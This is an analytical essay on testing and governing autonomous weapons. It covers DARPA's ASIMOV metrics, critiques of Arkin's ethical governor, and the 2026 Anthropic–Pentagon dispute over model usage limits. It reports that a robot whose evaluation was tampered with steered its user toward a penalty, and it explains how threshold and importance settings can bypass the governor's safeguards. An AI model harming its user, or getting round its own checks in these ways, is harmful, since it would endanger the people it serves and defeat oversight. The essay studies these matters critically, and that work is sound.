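Engineers have long used "technology readiness levels" to describe how close an invention is to being usable. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), a call for bids, proposes adding autonomy readiness levels, which would rate a weapon on each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Contractors have to break these principles down into things they can record in a simulator, such as whether the weapon checked a list of forbidden targets or could have moved on to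 another target.

DARPA judges the contractors' tests by three measures:

- Coverage is the share of situations that the test can score. If it can score 800 out of 1,000, its coverage is 80%. The target is 80% in the programme's first phase and 95% in its second.
- Repeatability is the share of slightly different versions of a situation that receive the same score. If 30 out of 50 do, repeatability is 60%. The targets are 68% and then 95%.
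- Compactness measures how much smaller the test can become while keeping 90% of its original coverage and reaching the second-phase target for repeatability. Cutting it from 100 inputs to 40 gives a compactness of 2.5. DARPA had not yet set a target.

These are sensible things to want from a test, but they do little to show that its scores are right. DARPA's definitions refer to the "correct" level, which somebody has to determine. In its example of repeatability, the scores only have to match each other, so a test that gave the same wrong score every time would pass.

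DARPA also says a key part of the programme is adherence to the commander's intent, meaning what an operation is supposed to achieve. A weapon that misinterprets this intent could be very dangerous. But a weapon could also carry out an unlawful intent correctly, so tests need to score legality separately from obedience. DARPA's list of things to observe includes both the commander's intent and legal matters such as collateral damage, and DARPA asks bidders to explain how they would weight the different parts of the score.

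Researchers at the University of New South Wales, working with US defence funding, have shown how much can depend on those weights. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, compare two invented scenarios to see which is more suitable for an autonomous weapon. The first scores 15 for force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, and 4 for proportionality. The second scores 8 and 10. Three methods of calculating the weights give these totals:

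| Basis for the weights | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Total, scenario 1 | Total, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the simulated results | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Comparison between the two attributes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Comparison with an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

Two of the methods favour the first scenario and the other favours the second. If *w* is the weight on force protection, the first scenario wins when

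15*w* + 4(1 − *w*) > 8*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or equivalently *w* > 6/13, which is about 0.46.

The weapon and its simulated behaviour are the same in every row. Akay and colleagues take this sensitivity as a reason to include human judgement when setting the weights.

They start by assuming that an attribute should count for less if it hardly varies, and they apply this even to casualties that are high in every scenario. This makes sense for ranking options, because a harm that every option causes cannot help anyone choose between them. But it would be a very bad way to decide whether to attack at all, and they also suggest that an autonomous weapon could use their approach to calculate its own weights and then decide whether to fire.

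Kitware, another of the seven contractors, helped develop a working test with DARPA funding. In *REBAR*, Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) broke the Pentagon's five principles down into 135 things to record. They tried the test on a simulated drone that searches for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and reports it. They ran the simulation in 215 configurations that varied how well the equipment was hidden and how many civilians were nearby, among other things.

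The drone was good at recognising both military objects and bystanders, and it usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the configurations rated as easy. Diller and colleagues concluded that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. This is probably the best argument for such tests, because they revealed a specific fault before the drone could hurt anyone. Testing only object recognition and mission completion would not have revealed it.

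The readiness score is harder to interpret. It depends on a rating for "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100, and in the vehicle-detection example, that rating comes from the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. Fog makes it harder to tell a truck from a bus, but not to judge how many passengers' lives the truck is worth, a question that can also arise in clear weather.

A drone can also raise its score by failing a check. The score for a group of checks is the difficulty of the easiest one the drone passed, and failed checks don't count. In a worked example, a drone passes two checks with difficulties of 30 and 80, so it scores 30. On the next run it fails the easier check, and its score rises to 80. A separate confidence figure reveals the failure by falling from 100% to 50%, but an official who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved.

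### What a passing score could prove

Passing a test shows that the software agreed with whoever decided the right answers. For many rules this matters little, because lawyers already agree on them, such as the rule that an army may not bomb a working hospital for no reason. It matters more for proportionality. *WARBENCH* uses an expert-written checklist that compares military advantage with expected harm on the basis of past cases. Other competent lawyers might have written a different checklist, under which some plans that failed would have passed.

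Engineers make similar choices. In the drone test's example, the software passes the vehicle check if it detects a vehicle in at least half the camera frames that show one. Users can also adjust the tables that determine ethical difficulty. A test of Arkin's governor would need its own limits on civilian harm to score the governor against. If the officers who filled in the governor's table also set those limits, the governor would pass without anyone having checked their judgement.

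Simulation also makes the tests less like the battlefield. In Drinkall's crises, the list of actions labelled the hospital as a hospital, so a model never had to recognise one. DARPA acknowledges that artificial data cannot fully reproduce what sensors pick up in real situations, and it planned to compare some of the simulated data with recordings from the field. It says ASIMOV is meant to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations, not how well they detect objects. Testing the two separately helps engineers find the cause of a failure, so the drone test can replace the camera's detections with perfect information. But a civilian is in as much danger when the software mistakes them for a soldier as when it wrongly judges their death proportionate. A weapon would need to pass separate tests of detection and reasoning, and then a test of both working together.

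The number of trials also limits what a pass can prove. If a weapon acts unlawfully in a share *p* of situations, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without an unlawful act is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect record in *n* trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than that. After 136 perfect trials, as many as there are scenarios in *WARBENCH*, the true rate could still be about 2%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an unlawful act. A simulator can run that many, and Diller and colleagues designed theirs to produce tens of thousands of variations.

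But the calculation assumes that real attacks resemble the trials, and an enemy has good reason to make them differ. Soldiers who learn that a weapon ignores ambulances will be tempted to travel in them, and soldiers who learn that it mistakes tractors for tanks may park tractors as decoys. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that some failures may emerge only after deployment. It recommends international standards for validating autonomous weapons, including limits on how far performance may drop when conditions change, and argues that these standards must be updated as new failures are discovered.

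A software update that fixes one fault can introduce another, and the compressed models in *WARBENCH* lost most of their compliance with the law although nobody had meant to change how they treated it. Passing a test is therefore evidence only about one version of the software, with particular sensors, in the conditions that the test covered. An army relying on that result would have to repeat the test after every update and use the weapon only in those conditions.

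## Is following programmed rules the same as acting morally?

A weapon whose software works perfectly could still face the objection that obeying rules is not the same as acting morally. Such a weapon would never mistake a civilian for a soldier, would always have the facts it needs and would never break a stored rule. If Matthias is right, it would still have no agreed moral standard to follow and no conscience. The philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that it could not exercise moral judgement or act for moral reasons, however well it behaved.

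### An engine's speed and a moral standard

Matthias considers the name "ethical governor" itself misleading. A governor on a steam engine keeps the speed nearly constant when the load or driving power changes, as the physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained in *On Governors*. Watt's version has two weights on arms that spin with the engine. When the engine runs too fast, the weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, and when it runs too slowly, they drop and the valve opens.

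Engineers call this negative feedback. The device responds to any difference between the actual speed and a set speed by pushing the other way:

change in speed = −*k* × (actual speed − set speed).

If *k* is 0.5 and the set speed is 100 revolutions per minute, an engine running at 110 slows to 105, then 102.5, then 101.25.

To control ethics like this, a robot would need a "reference ethical action" to aim for and some measure of how far its own action was from it. Matthias denies that this describes moral behaviour. He told Reisener and Lehr (2012), in *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, that no single moral system captures what people do when they act morally. They follow Kant's ethics in one situation and Aristotle's in another, so a programmer has no agreed value to enter. Choosing a moral standard also doesn't make it right, whereas the right speed for a mill is whatever speed its owner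 picks to suit the machinery.

This criticism applies better to the metaphor than to the software. Arkin's governor works more like a gate. It either allows an attack or blocks it, and does not measure a deviation and correct it. The ethical adaptor, which switches off weapons after a bad strike, is closer to a feedback loop, but it responds mainly to errors in predicting damage, not to departures from a moral standard.

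Arkin could also answer that the laws of war supply the set value. This answer works for a rule against bombing hospitals, but not for proportionality, where the law gives no figure and so Matthias's objection still applies.

### Airliners over Kosovo

Matthias also argues that Arkin's concept conflates laws, rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. In the interview with Reisener and Lehr, he used the example of the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict, which Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target while it is flying over enemy territory. Matthias reads the second rule as covering every aircraft in enemy airspace under the control of the enemy's civil aviation authority, including airliners. An airliner would then be both protected and a legitimate target. He concludes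 that the rules contradict each other and cannot serve as a binding guide to conduct.

The governor could handle this conflict. If someone entered the first rule as a prohibition and the second as an obligation to fire, both would apply to the airliner. The governor checks prohibitions first, so it would block the attack. A human pilot would probably also hold fire, but by understanding what the rules are for and so reading "enemy aircraft" as "enemy military aircraft". The governor's result depends on the order someone chose for the checks. If only that order were reversed, the weapon would shoot down the airliner.

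The more serious confusion is about who can change the rules. States make the laws of war and can change them only by agreement or long practice, while a commander can rewrite the rules of engagement overnight. But nobody can change what is morally right by issuing an order. If a commander lifts a ban on firing near a village, shooting there no longer breaches orders, but it may be just as wrong as before.

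Arkin's format records the source of each constraint, but the interpreter evaluates only the constraint's logical form. Since every obligation to fire comes from the rules of engagement, a commander's order enters the "ethical" software as an obligation. The software may still be lawful and may still restrain the robot, but calling it "ethical" overstates what a list of orders and legal prohibitions can do.

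### Refusing what the rules allow

Matthias argues that the governor's largest omission is conscience. In his view, the governor leaves out dissent, which is central to morality because a moral person sometimes refuses to do what the rules permit or require.

In the interview with Reisener and Lehr, Matthias takes his examples from dictatorships. Some Germans under the Third Reich saved lives by refusing orders, and he asks what would have happened if the regime had had programmable robots that carried out every order, however immoral. During the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in 2010, some soldiers refused to fire on their fellow citizens. He thinks machines in their place would have fired.

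Arkin's design is a partial answer to the objection that a programmed weapon would obey unconditionally, because its governor blocks any attack that violates a prohibition, even if a commander has ordered it. An order to shoot prisoners would fail as long as the ban was still in memory. Many of the worst orders in history were illegal under the laws of war, and a governor programmed with those laws would have stopped some of them.

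A soldier can refuse to fire even when every rule in force permits the shot, but the governor can refuse only what its rules forbid. Two people can change those prohibitions or override them for a single attack. A regime that wanted to kill prisoners would omit or delete the rule against it. Troops facing protesters may be enforcing domestic law instead of fighting a war, and a government can write domestic law to suit itself.

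Refusals also work differently when one program controls many weapons. If 2% of soldiers would refuse a particular order, and each decided independently, the chance that a unit of 100 contained at least one refuser would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Soldiers influence each other, and one soldier's refusal to fire may not stop the rest. But the soldier who refuses becomes a witness and may give others the courage to refuse. A hundred copies of the same program, given the same information, will all fire or all hold fire.

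Large language models complicate this question because they sometimes refuse requests that no explicit rule covers. But their refusals were erratic in the test by Li and colleagues, and an army that controls a model's training can also train it to refuse less.

Reisener and Lehr objected to Matthias that human soldiers also commit crimes. He replied that every shop has some shoplifters, yet nobody proposes that only machines should do the shopping. The analogy is weak because a few murderers do irreparable harm, while a shop can tolerate a few thefts. Conscience can also mislead people, and some soldiers have killed civilians out of conviction. Still, the examples show that human refusal has sometimes saved lives when the rules did not, and an army loses this protection if it replaces the people who might refuse. How much it would lose depends on how often soldiers refuse, and Matthias gives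 no figures.

### Petrov's false alarm

People often cite Stanislav Petrov as proof that a human should stay in charge of weapons. Petrov was a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to evaluate such warnings and pass them up the chain of command, not to launch anything.

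Petrov reported a false alarm because he thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Petrov's case is less about conscience than people often assume. He doubted that the missiles existed, whereas the soldiers who refused to fire on protesters knew what they were looking at and thought the order was wrong. His reasons could even become rules. A program would have reached the same conclusion if it had been told to treat a warning of fewer than 100 missiles as false unless radar confirmed it.

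But nobody had given the warning system such a rule, and the system rated its own alarm as highly reliable. Petrov could question the equipment, using general knowledge about how a nuclear war would start. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping someone in place who can doubt a machine's reports. It is weaker evidence that people in general are a safeguard, since Petrov later thought that colleagues with purely military training would have passed the alarm on.

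### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that would not disappear when the technology improved. The first of their two arguments concerns codifiability, meaning whether people can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), set it out in roughly these steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement.
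2. People cannot codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues turn this into an objection to using the weapons by relying on the idea from just war theory that those who fight must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them.

They focus mostly on the second premise. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy went further, arguing that moral judgement does not depend on general principles at all, because it always responds to the details of a case.

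At a checkpoint, for example, the rule might be to fire on any car that fails to stop. Then a driver speeds through because he is taking a woman in labour to hospital, so the army adds an exception for medical emergencies. The enemy learns of it and puts a pregnant woman in a car full of explosives. The army adds a condition about the car's weight, but the next heavy car is carrying a family and everything it owns. A sensible soldier may still make a mistake, but does not need a new clause for each car.

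Purves and colleagues add that even philosophers who favour rules leave room for judgement. Mill accepted that rules of conduct need exceptions. Followers of Kant need judgement to formulate the maxim they will test, as Olson found.

The first premise has become less plausible over time. Danaher objected in 2015 that machine learning lets software infer its own principles from many sample cases, so nobody has to write a list. Large language models, which work without a complete moral code, have since made this objection much stronger. Danaher also mentioned brain emulation, which means copying a human brain's workings onto computer hardware, but nobody has done that.

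Purves and colleagues could reply that producing sensible verdicts is not the same as judging. They leave open what judgement requires, but list consciousness, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together as possible requirements. But this reply makes the argument depend on a disputed claim about machine minds instead of the impossibility of writing morality down. They admit that their premises might be false, but insist that if the premises are true, they hold for every future machine. Danaher thinks both premises are too uncertain to persuade everyone to give up the weapons.

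The codifiability argument still has force against the governor itself, because the governor works from a list. Machine learning brings a different danger, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener described in 1954. The political theorist Elke Schwarz quotes him in "Engineering Moral Failure?", a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025). Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn will be "completely literal minded", while one that learns need not make the decisions people would have made or would accept. The governor's designers had kept machine learning out of it for much the same reason.

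### The case for impartial machines

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that anyone who values the rule of law should want to automate it as far as possible. The point of the rule of law is that everyone lives under the same impartial principles, but the people who apply those principles are biased, tired and weak-willed, and they overreact. A robot need not have these faults. Fallible people would write its program, but they could take their time and have colleagues and outside groups check it for bias.

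One of his examples is a civil war in which an outside power wants to help one side. If it supplies ordinary weapons, that side may use them to take revenge for old religious conflicts. Autonomous weapons programmed by the outside power might win the war without the revenge, making a lasting peace more likely.

MacIntosh also thinks critics set the standard too high. Police officers do not write laws and judges do not make arrests, so nobody needs to master all of morality to do one job in the system. A weapon would need only the part of morality its task involves.

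He considers the objection that law is an argument about ambiguous principles, which no machine can simply apply. He answers that law is only ever "good enough". He imagines a machine that picks at random among the interpretations offered by the parties to a case, then searches earlier cases and statutes for premises that support its choice. If it finds none, it tries another interpretation. People who did not know the choice was random might find the verdicts acceptable.

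This answer undermines his main argument. If two interpretations are equally defensible and the machine picks between them at random, two identical cases have only a 50% chance of receiving the same verdict. The machine would be free of prejudice but not consistent. Its designers could make it repeat its first choice, but then one random choice might decide thousands of attacks. Unlike the losing party in a court case, someone killed in a strike also can't appeal the decision.

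The case for impartial machines is much stronger when a rule is clear and people break it out of anger or fatigue, as with the ban on shooting prisoners. But consistency has no value in itself. A machine that always applied a cruel rule would be worse than soldiers who sometimes disobeyed it.

MacIntosh concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He accepts that understanding law includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, and that a robot with "blind" obedience would not fully understand law. He also holds that people should let a machine choose its own behaviour only if it can do the right things for the right reasons, at least in the situations it will face. Such a machine would have to justify its choices, learn from criticism and have goals of its own, and he thinks a full moral agent would also have to care whether it achieved them. He believes engineers might eventually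 build such a machine, but the governor is nothing like it.

### Right acts and right reasons

The other argument by Purves and colleagues grants that a weapon might behave better than a soldier. They distinguish mistakes about facts, mistakes in carrying out a decision, and mistakes in moral judgement, and they accept that machines may make fewer of the first two. Danaher illustrates the difficulty this creates for them with a human soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon that has no moral judgement but does so only 5% of the time. In 100 attacks, the weapon would hit 15 fewer wrong targets. Preferring the soldier therefore takes some further reason, and Purves and colleagues offer one that can be set out like this:

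1. There is a serious moral reason against letting something decide whom to kill if it cannot act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take some consideration to count in favour of the act, which requires a belief or a similar attitude.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such attitudes.
4. Therefore, there is a serious moral reason against letting an autonomous weapon decide whom to kill, even if it never attacks the wrong person.

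Purves and colleagues defend the first premise with two examples. In one, a racist joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country is fighting a just war against them, and he kills only enemy soldiers who are lawful targets. Most people would still find it disturbing to send him. In the other, a sociopathic soldier obeys every rule, but moral reasons do not move him. Armies may admit a few such people by accident, but Purves and colleagues think deliberately recruiting many of them would be quite different. In their view, an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. They also appeal to the traditional requirement in just war theory that those who fight must have a right intention.

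The examples prove less than they seem to. The racist disturbs people because of his hatred, which a weapon does not have. The sociopath is more like a weapon, but anyone would worry about what he might do when his officers weren't watching. Although the example stipulates that he always obeys the rules, that worry is hard to put aside, so the unease may come from the risk and have little to do with his reasons.

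Purves and colleagues also accept an awkward consequence of the argument. The objection applies to a mine that could tell soldiers from children, because it would be choosing whom to kill without the right reasons, but not to an ordinary landmine, which doesn't choose anyone. They answer that sparing the children also counts, and that the better mine could be an improvement overall. In general, they do not claim that acting without reasons makes autonomous weapons absolutely impermissible, since large enough moral benefits could outweigh the objection.

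Young, in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), argues that we should compare autonomous weapons with the soldiers armies actually have. Young considers the weapons morally preferable because they cannot act for the wrong reasons, whereas these soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons but may not. Only ideal soldiers would be preferable to the weapons because of their reasons, and the chance to save lives could outweigh even that preference. This argument is persuasive if bad reasons are worse than none. It will not persuade someone who thinks killing always requires a good reason, because a weapon never has one and a soldier lacks one only sometimes.

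Others attack the argument's account of machines. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, calls the argument unsound. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* holds that future robots will act on internal states like beliefs, desires and values, which would contradict the third premise. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both arguments by Purves and colleagues and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. One difficulty is that the argument describes the weapon as deciding whom to kill while denying that it has any reasons. If it has no reasons, perhaps the people who programmed and deployed it make the decisions instead.

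The right-reasons argument is therefore only a modest consideration against these weapons, and saving enough lives would outweigh it. It is also separate from the objection that killing by machine disrespects the dead, which Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later examined in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*.

### Sparing soldiers the burden of killing

Some defenders of autonomous weapons see the lack of a conscience as an advantage. Schwarz discusses an argument by Cappuccio and colleagues from 2022, which runs as follows:

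1. Only beings with a conscience risk trauma when someone orders them to kill.
2. Reducing the trauma of war is a moral imperative.
3. Therefore, armies ought to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons.

In 2021, MacIntosh described delegating the choice of whom to kill to a machine that is "morally discerning but morally conscienceless", so that no commander has to carry the burden alone.

Schwarz objects that this reasoning includes the harm that killing does to the killer but leaves out the person who dies. She connects the omission to a habit of treating ethics as an engineering problem, in which a philosopher assigns weights to a few variables and calculates the answer. The result depends on which variables the philosopher chose to include, even though it looks objective.

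She is right about this argument. As it stands, it would also support giving soldiers a drug that stopped them feeling anything when they killed. Most people would hesitate to do that, because reluctance to kill protects the people on the other side. Matthias praised this same reluctance in the soldiers who would not fire on crowds. Preventing psychological injury to soldiers counts in favour of the weapons, but a calculation that includes that injury should also include the killings that reluctance prevents.

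Schwarz sees moral agency as social. People learn morality by living among others whom they can hurt and who can hurt them, and they act knowing that others will judge them. She draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who holds that moral agents reflect on rules rather than merely follow them, especially when the duties of two roles conflict. An army medic who is also under orders to guard a prisoner must decide which duty comes first. If a weapon's software ranked its duties in advance, the weapon would resolve such a conflict without reflection.

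On this account, software with an ethics module is not a moral agent, even if people call it a teammate. But Schwarz's conclusion does not settle whether a weapon needs to be a moral agent, and people do not expect a rifle to be one.

### Does a weapon need to be moral?

The most effective reply to the critics is to accept that the weapon doesn't make moral judgements and leave them to the officer who uses it. A conscientious officer could use an autonomous weapon only in places where the features it recognises are enough to make an attack permissible. For example, an officer who turns on a ship's gun in open water, knowing that anything approaching at a certain speed is a missile, has already supplied the moral judgement and the reasons, so the gun only has to stay within its limits.

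This reply defeats the codifiability argument for simple settings, because the gun doesn't need to make judgments. It also answers the right-reasons argument, because the officer has a good reason for each shot the gun will fire. And it makes the weapon more like ordinary arms. A gunner who shells a set of coordinates often doesn't know who is there, and nobody concludes that the shell should have reasons.

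The reply that the weapon is a mere tool becomes weaker as the officer knows less about what the weapon will encounter. An officer who sends a weapon into a town for a day, with orders to attack anyone who fits a profile, has a reason for the policy but not for killing any particular man. If a man who fits the profile is trying to desert, the officer never considered that, and the weapon cannot. An ethical governor is supposed to make such missions acceptable by judging each attack on the spot, but critics say a list of rules is not enough for that. A defender who calls the weapon a mere tool therefore cannot also rely on the governor to replace the judgement of a person who is present.

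Matthias's point about dissent holds even for a weapon that is only a tool. A government that orders an attack on its own citizens needs many soldiers to cooperate, but it needs fewer people if machines do the shooting. An army could require several officers to approve each deployment, which would restore some chance of refusal. But the officers would have to decide before the weapon reached the citizens, and they might never see them.

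## Who decides which rules the weapon enforces?

In Arkin's design, the army that uses the weapon also chooses which rules the weapon enforces. Matthias argues that this creates a conflict of interest, which was absent with the governor on a steam engine, and that this conflict makes effective control of the robot impossible.

### An engine owner and an army

The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work because, if it fails, the engine can race and wreck the machinery, and the owner pays for the damage. An army has a different incentive, because a moral constraint makes a difference only when it stops an attack the robot would otherwise have made. When the governor kept the simulated drone from attacking fighters at a funeral, the army lost a target and the enemy benefited.

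Matthias told Reisener and Lehr that morality is supposed to be impartial, so a faithful version of it would sometimes favour the enemy. He expects armies to prevent this by programming an interpretation of morality that favours their own side.

The contrast with steam is less sharp than Matthias suggests. Nineteenth-century steamboat crews sometimes tied down the boiler's safety valve to gain speed, which endangered their passengers. Like the ethical governor, the valve protected people who had no control over it. Governments eventually sent outside inspectors. Control is therefore possible despite a conflict of interest, but the conflict is a good reason not to let those who would gain from breaking a rule check whether it is followed.

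### What armies gain from restraint

Armies have their own reasons to want constraints that work. A massacre can turn allies and local people against an army, undisciplined troops are hard to command, and officers can go to prison for war crimes. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, which would make little sense if armies only wanted to attack more freely. Matthias goes too far when he says the military has no interest in moral software that works.

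How much these reasons restrain an army depends partly on whether anyone would find out about a violation. Suppose an army considers only its own interests. Let *A* be the advantage it would gain from a forbidden attack, *L* the loss it would suffer if the violation came to light, and *q* the probability of that happening. The army does better to keep the constraint if

*q* × *L* > *A*.

If *L* is 20 times *A*, then *q* must be above 5%. It is far higher when an army bombs a marked hospital, because survivors and reporters will see the ruins. A small change to a number in the software is much harder to detect. Suppose an army lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 for the weapon that hunts military trucks. The weapon will hit more civilian trucks, but it would have hit some at the stricter setting too. Without the weapon's records, an investigator who finds one burnt-out civilian truck cannot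 tell which setting was in use.

Self-interest is therefore a reasonable safeguard against conspicuous crimes, but a poor one against small adjustments that few people see. Many officers would keep a constraint because they think it is right, even if it put their own side at a disadvantage, but outsiders could not check that they had.

### The settings people control

People can change what the governor permits without rewriting its program:

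| Setting | Who controls it | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of engagement | Commanders, for each mission | Create an obligation to fire or widen the kill zone |
| Certainty threshold | People preparing the mission | Let the robot fire at less certain targets |
| Table of acceptable civilian harm | Arkin's team, in the prototype | Permit more deaths for the same target |
| Importance of the target | A person who assigns the score | Move the target to a more permissive row of the table |
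| Activity field of a constraint | People configuring the mission | Switch off a rule |
| Override | An operator and a second person | Permit an attack that the governor has blocked |

Matthias's main complaint is that a secret circle of military officials writes the rules of engagement with no democratic mandate, and that nobody can identify these officials afterwards or hold them to account. The secrecy is not total, since he took his own example, the rules for Kosovo, from Arkin's published book. But the public usually has no say in such rules before a mission.

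A constraint marked inactive in its activity field stays in the robot's memory, but the interpreter does not apply it during that mission. An inspector who checked only the list of stored rules could find the ban on attacking hospitals and not realise that someone had switched it off.

Requiring two people to change the stored laws of war or override a block protects against a single reckless officer. If one officer in 100 would wrongly loosen a rule, and two officers decide independently, the chance that both would do so is 1 in 10,000. But if a general orders both to loosen the rule, their decisions are no longer independent, and the second officer adds little protection.

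The team described no such requirement for the threshold or the importance score, which leaves a way around the safeguards. Suppose a commander wants to bomb the convoy near the crowded apartment block, but the governor finds no release point that spares the building. An override would need two people and would alert military lawyers. Raising the convoy's importance from 2 to 5 could produce the same strike, and the governor would record it as permissible.

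### A helpful robot turned against its user

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested how easily someone could turn a helpful robot against the person it was built to help. They used two humanoid robots. One played a human choosing between two buttons, one of which brought a reward and the other a penalty. The second robot, the assistant, had the right answer and could predict the "human's" choice. When the "human" headed for the wrong button, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

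The researchers then slightly changed how the assistant evaluated outcomes, and it took the reward for itself, whatever the "human" was trying to do. After another small change, it steered the "human" towards the penalty, although it gained nothing from this. All three versions used the same ability to predict what the "human" would do, and that ability is as useful for harming someone as for helping them.

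Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising". It does not show how likely such tampering is, and it applies less directly to the governor, which only blocks attacks. Disabling the governor would leave an ordinary autonomous weapon, which is dangerous but not a new kind of threat. The obligations to fire are more concerning because they specify what the weapon must attack.

The researchers worried about dishonest manufacturers, users who choose bad settings by mistake or on purpose, and hackers. They thought the best protection against bad settings was to have no adjustable ethics settings. An army could hardly accept this, since its rules of engagement change from mission to mission. To defend against hackers, they considered having the robot confirm its rules with a secure server and operate without explicit ethics if the check failed. A weapon would be safer if it defaulted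 to not firing.

They concluded that the risk of someone corrupting a robot's ethics raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines, such as driverless cars. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018), Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but that he was no longer sure.

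### Public code and military secrets

Matthias makes three demands of anyone who wants to take moral robots seriously. The public must be able to inspect the whole program, it must have democratic approval and oversight, and independent people, not the military, must design and build its moral parts. He asks who has ever read and approved the code, and whether the enemy can see it, since enemy soldiers also have an interest in moral treatment. Matthias, who worked as a software developer for more than a decade, points out that publishing a rule does not guarantee that the program follows it.

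The military argument for secrecy is that an enemy could exploit the details. If a weapon never fires within 200 metres of a cultural landmark, an enemy who knows this can park rocket launchers 150 metres from a mosque, which also puts the worshippers in danger. Knowing the certainty threshold would help the enemy design decoys and disguises, and hackers with access to the code could look for faults in it.

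These are good reasons to hide numbers but not principles, since every army already knows that the law protects hospitals. An army could publish the governor's program and general rules but keep its distances and thresholds secret, as cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the keys secret. But those numbers contain much of the moral content, because they help determine how much risk civilians bear. Someone outside the chain of command would still need to see them, such as cleared inspectors or a legislative committee meeting in private. The public would have to trust these reviewers, but they would have less to gain from a loose setting than the army would.

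Democratic approval also has a limit that Matthias does not discuss in the interview. The civilians near a strike often live in another country and cannot vote in the one that sends the weapon. A legislature could openly approve a table that accepts many foreign deaths to save a few of its own soldiers. Citizens could vote that legislature out, but the table it approved would not be impartial. Independent authors might write a fairer one, although nobody would have elected them. Matthias wants both independence and democratic approval, but he does not say who should prevail if the legislature rejects the independent authors' table.

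### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the US government and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly over who may limit a military's use of an AI model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

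In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense One (2026) reported that the department's new AI strategy then required "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services.

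In February, Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the guardrails such weapons need do not exist yet. He said the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. He also acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

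The department objected to a supplier having the final word. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later wrote that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, and that authority over operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

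A practical argument supports this position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of software the military depends on. A commander who plans around a model needs to know beforehand what it will refuse to do.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. The government then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and designated it a supply chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws.

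In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The majority cited the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The dissenting judge argued that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits does not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

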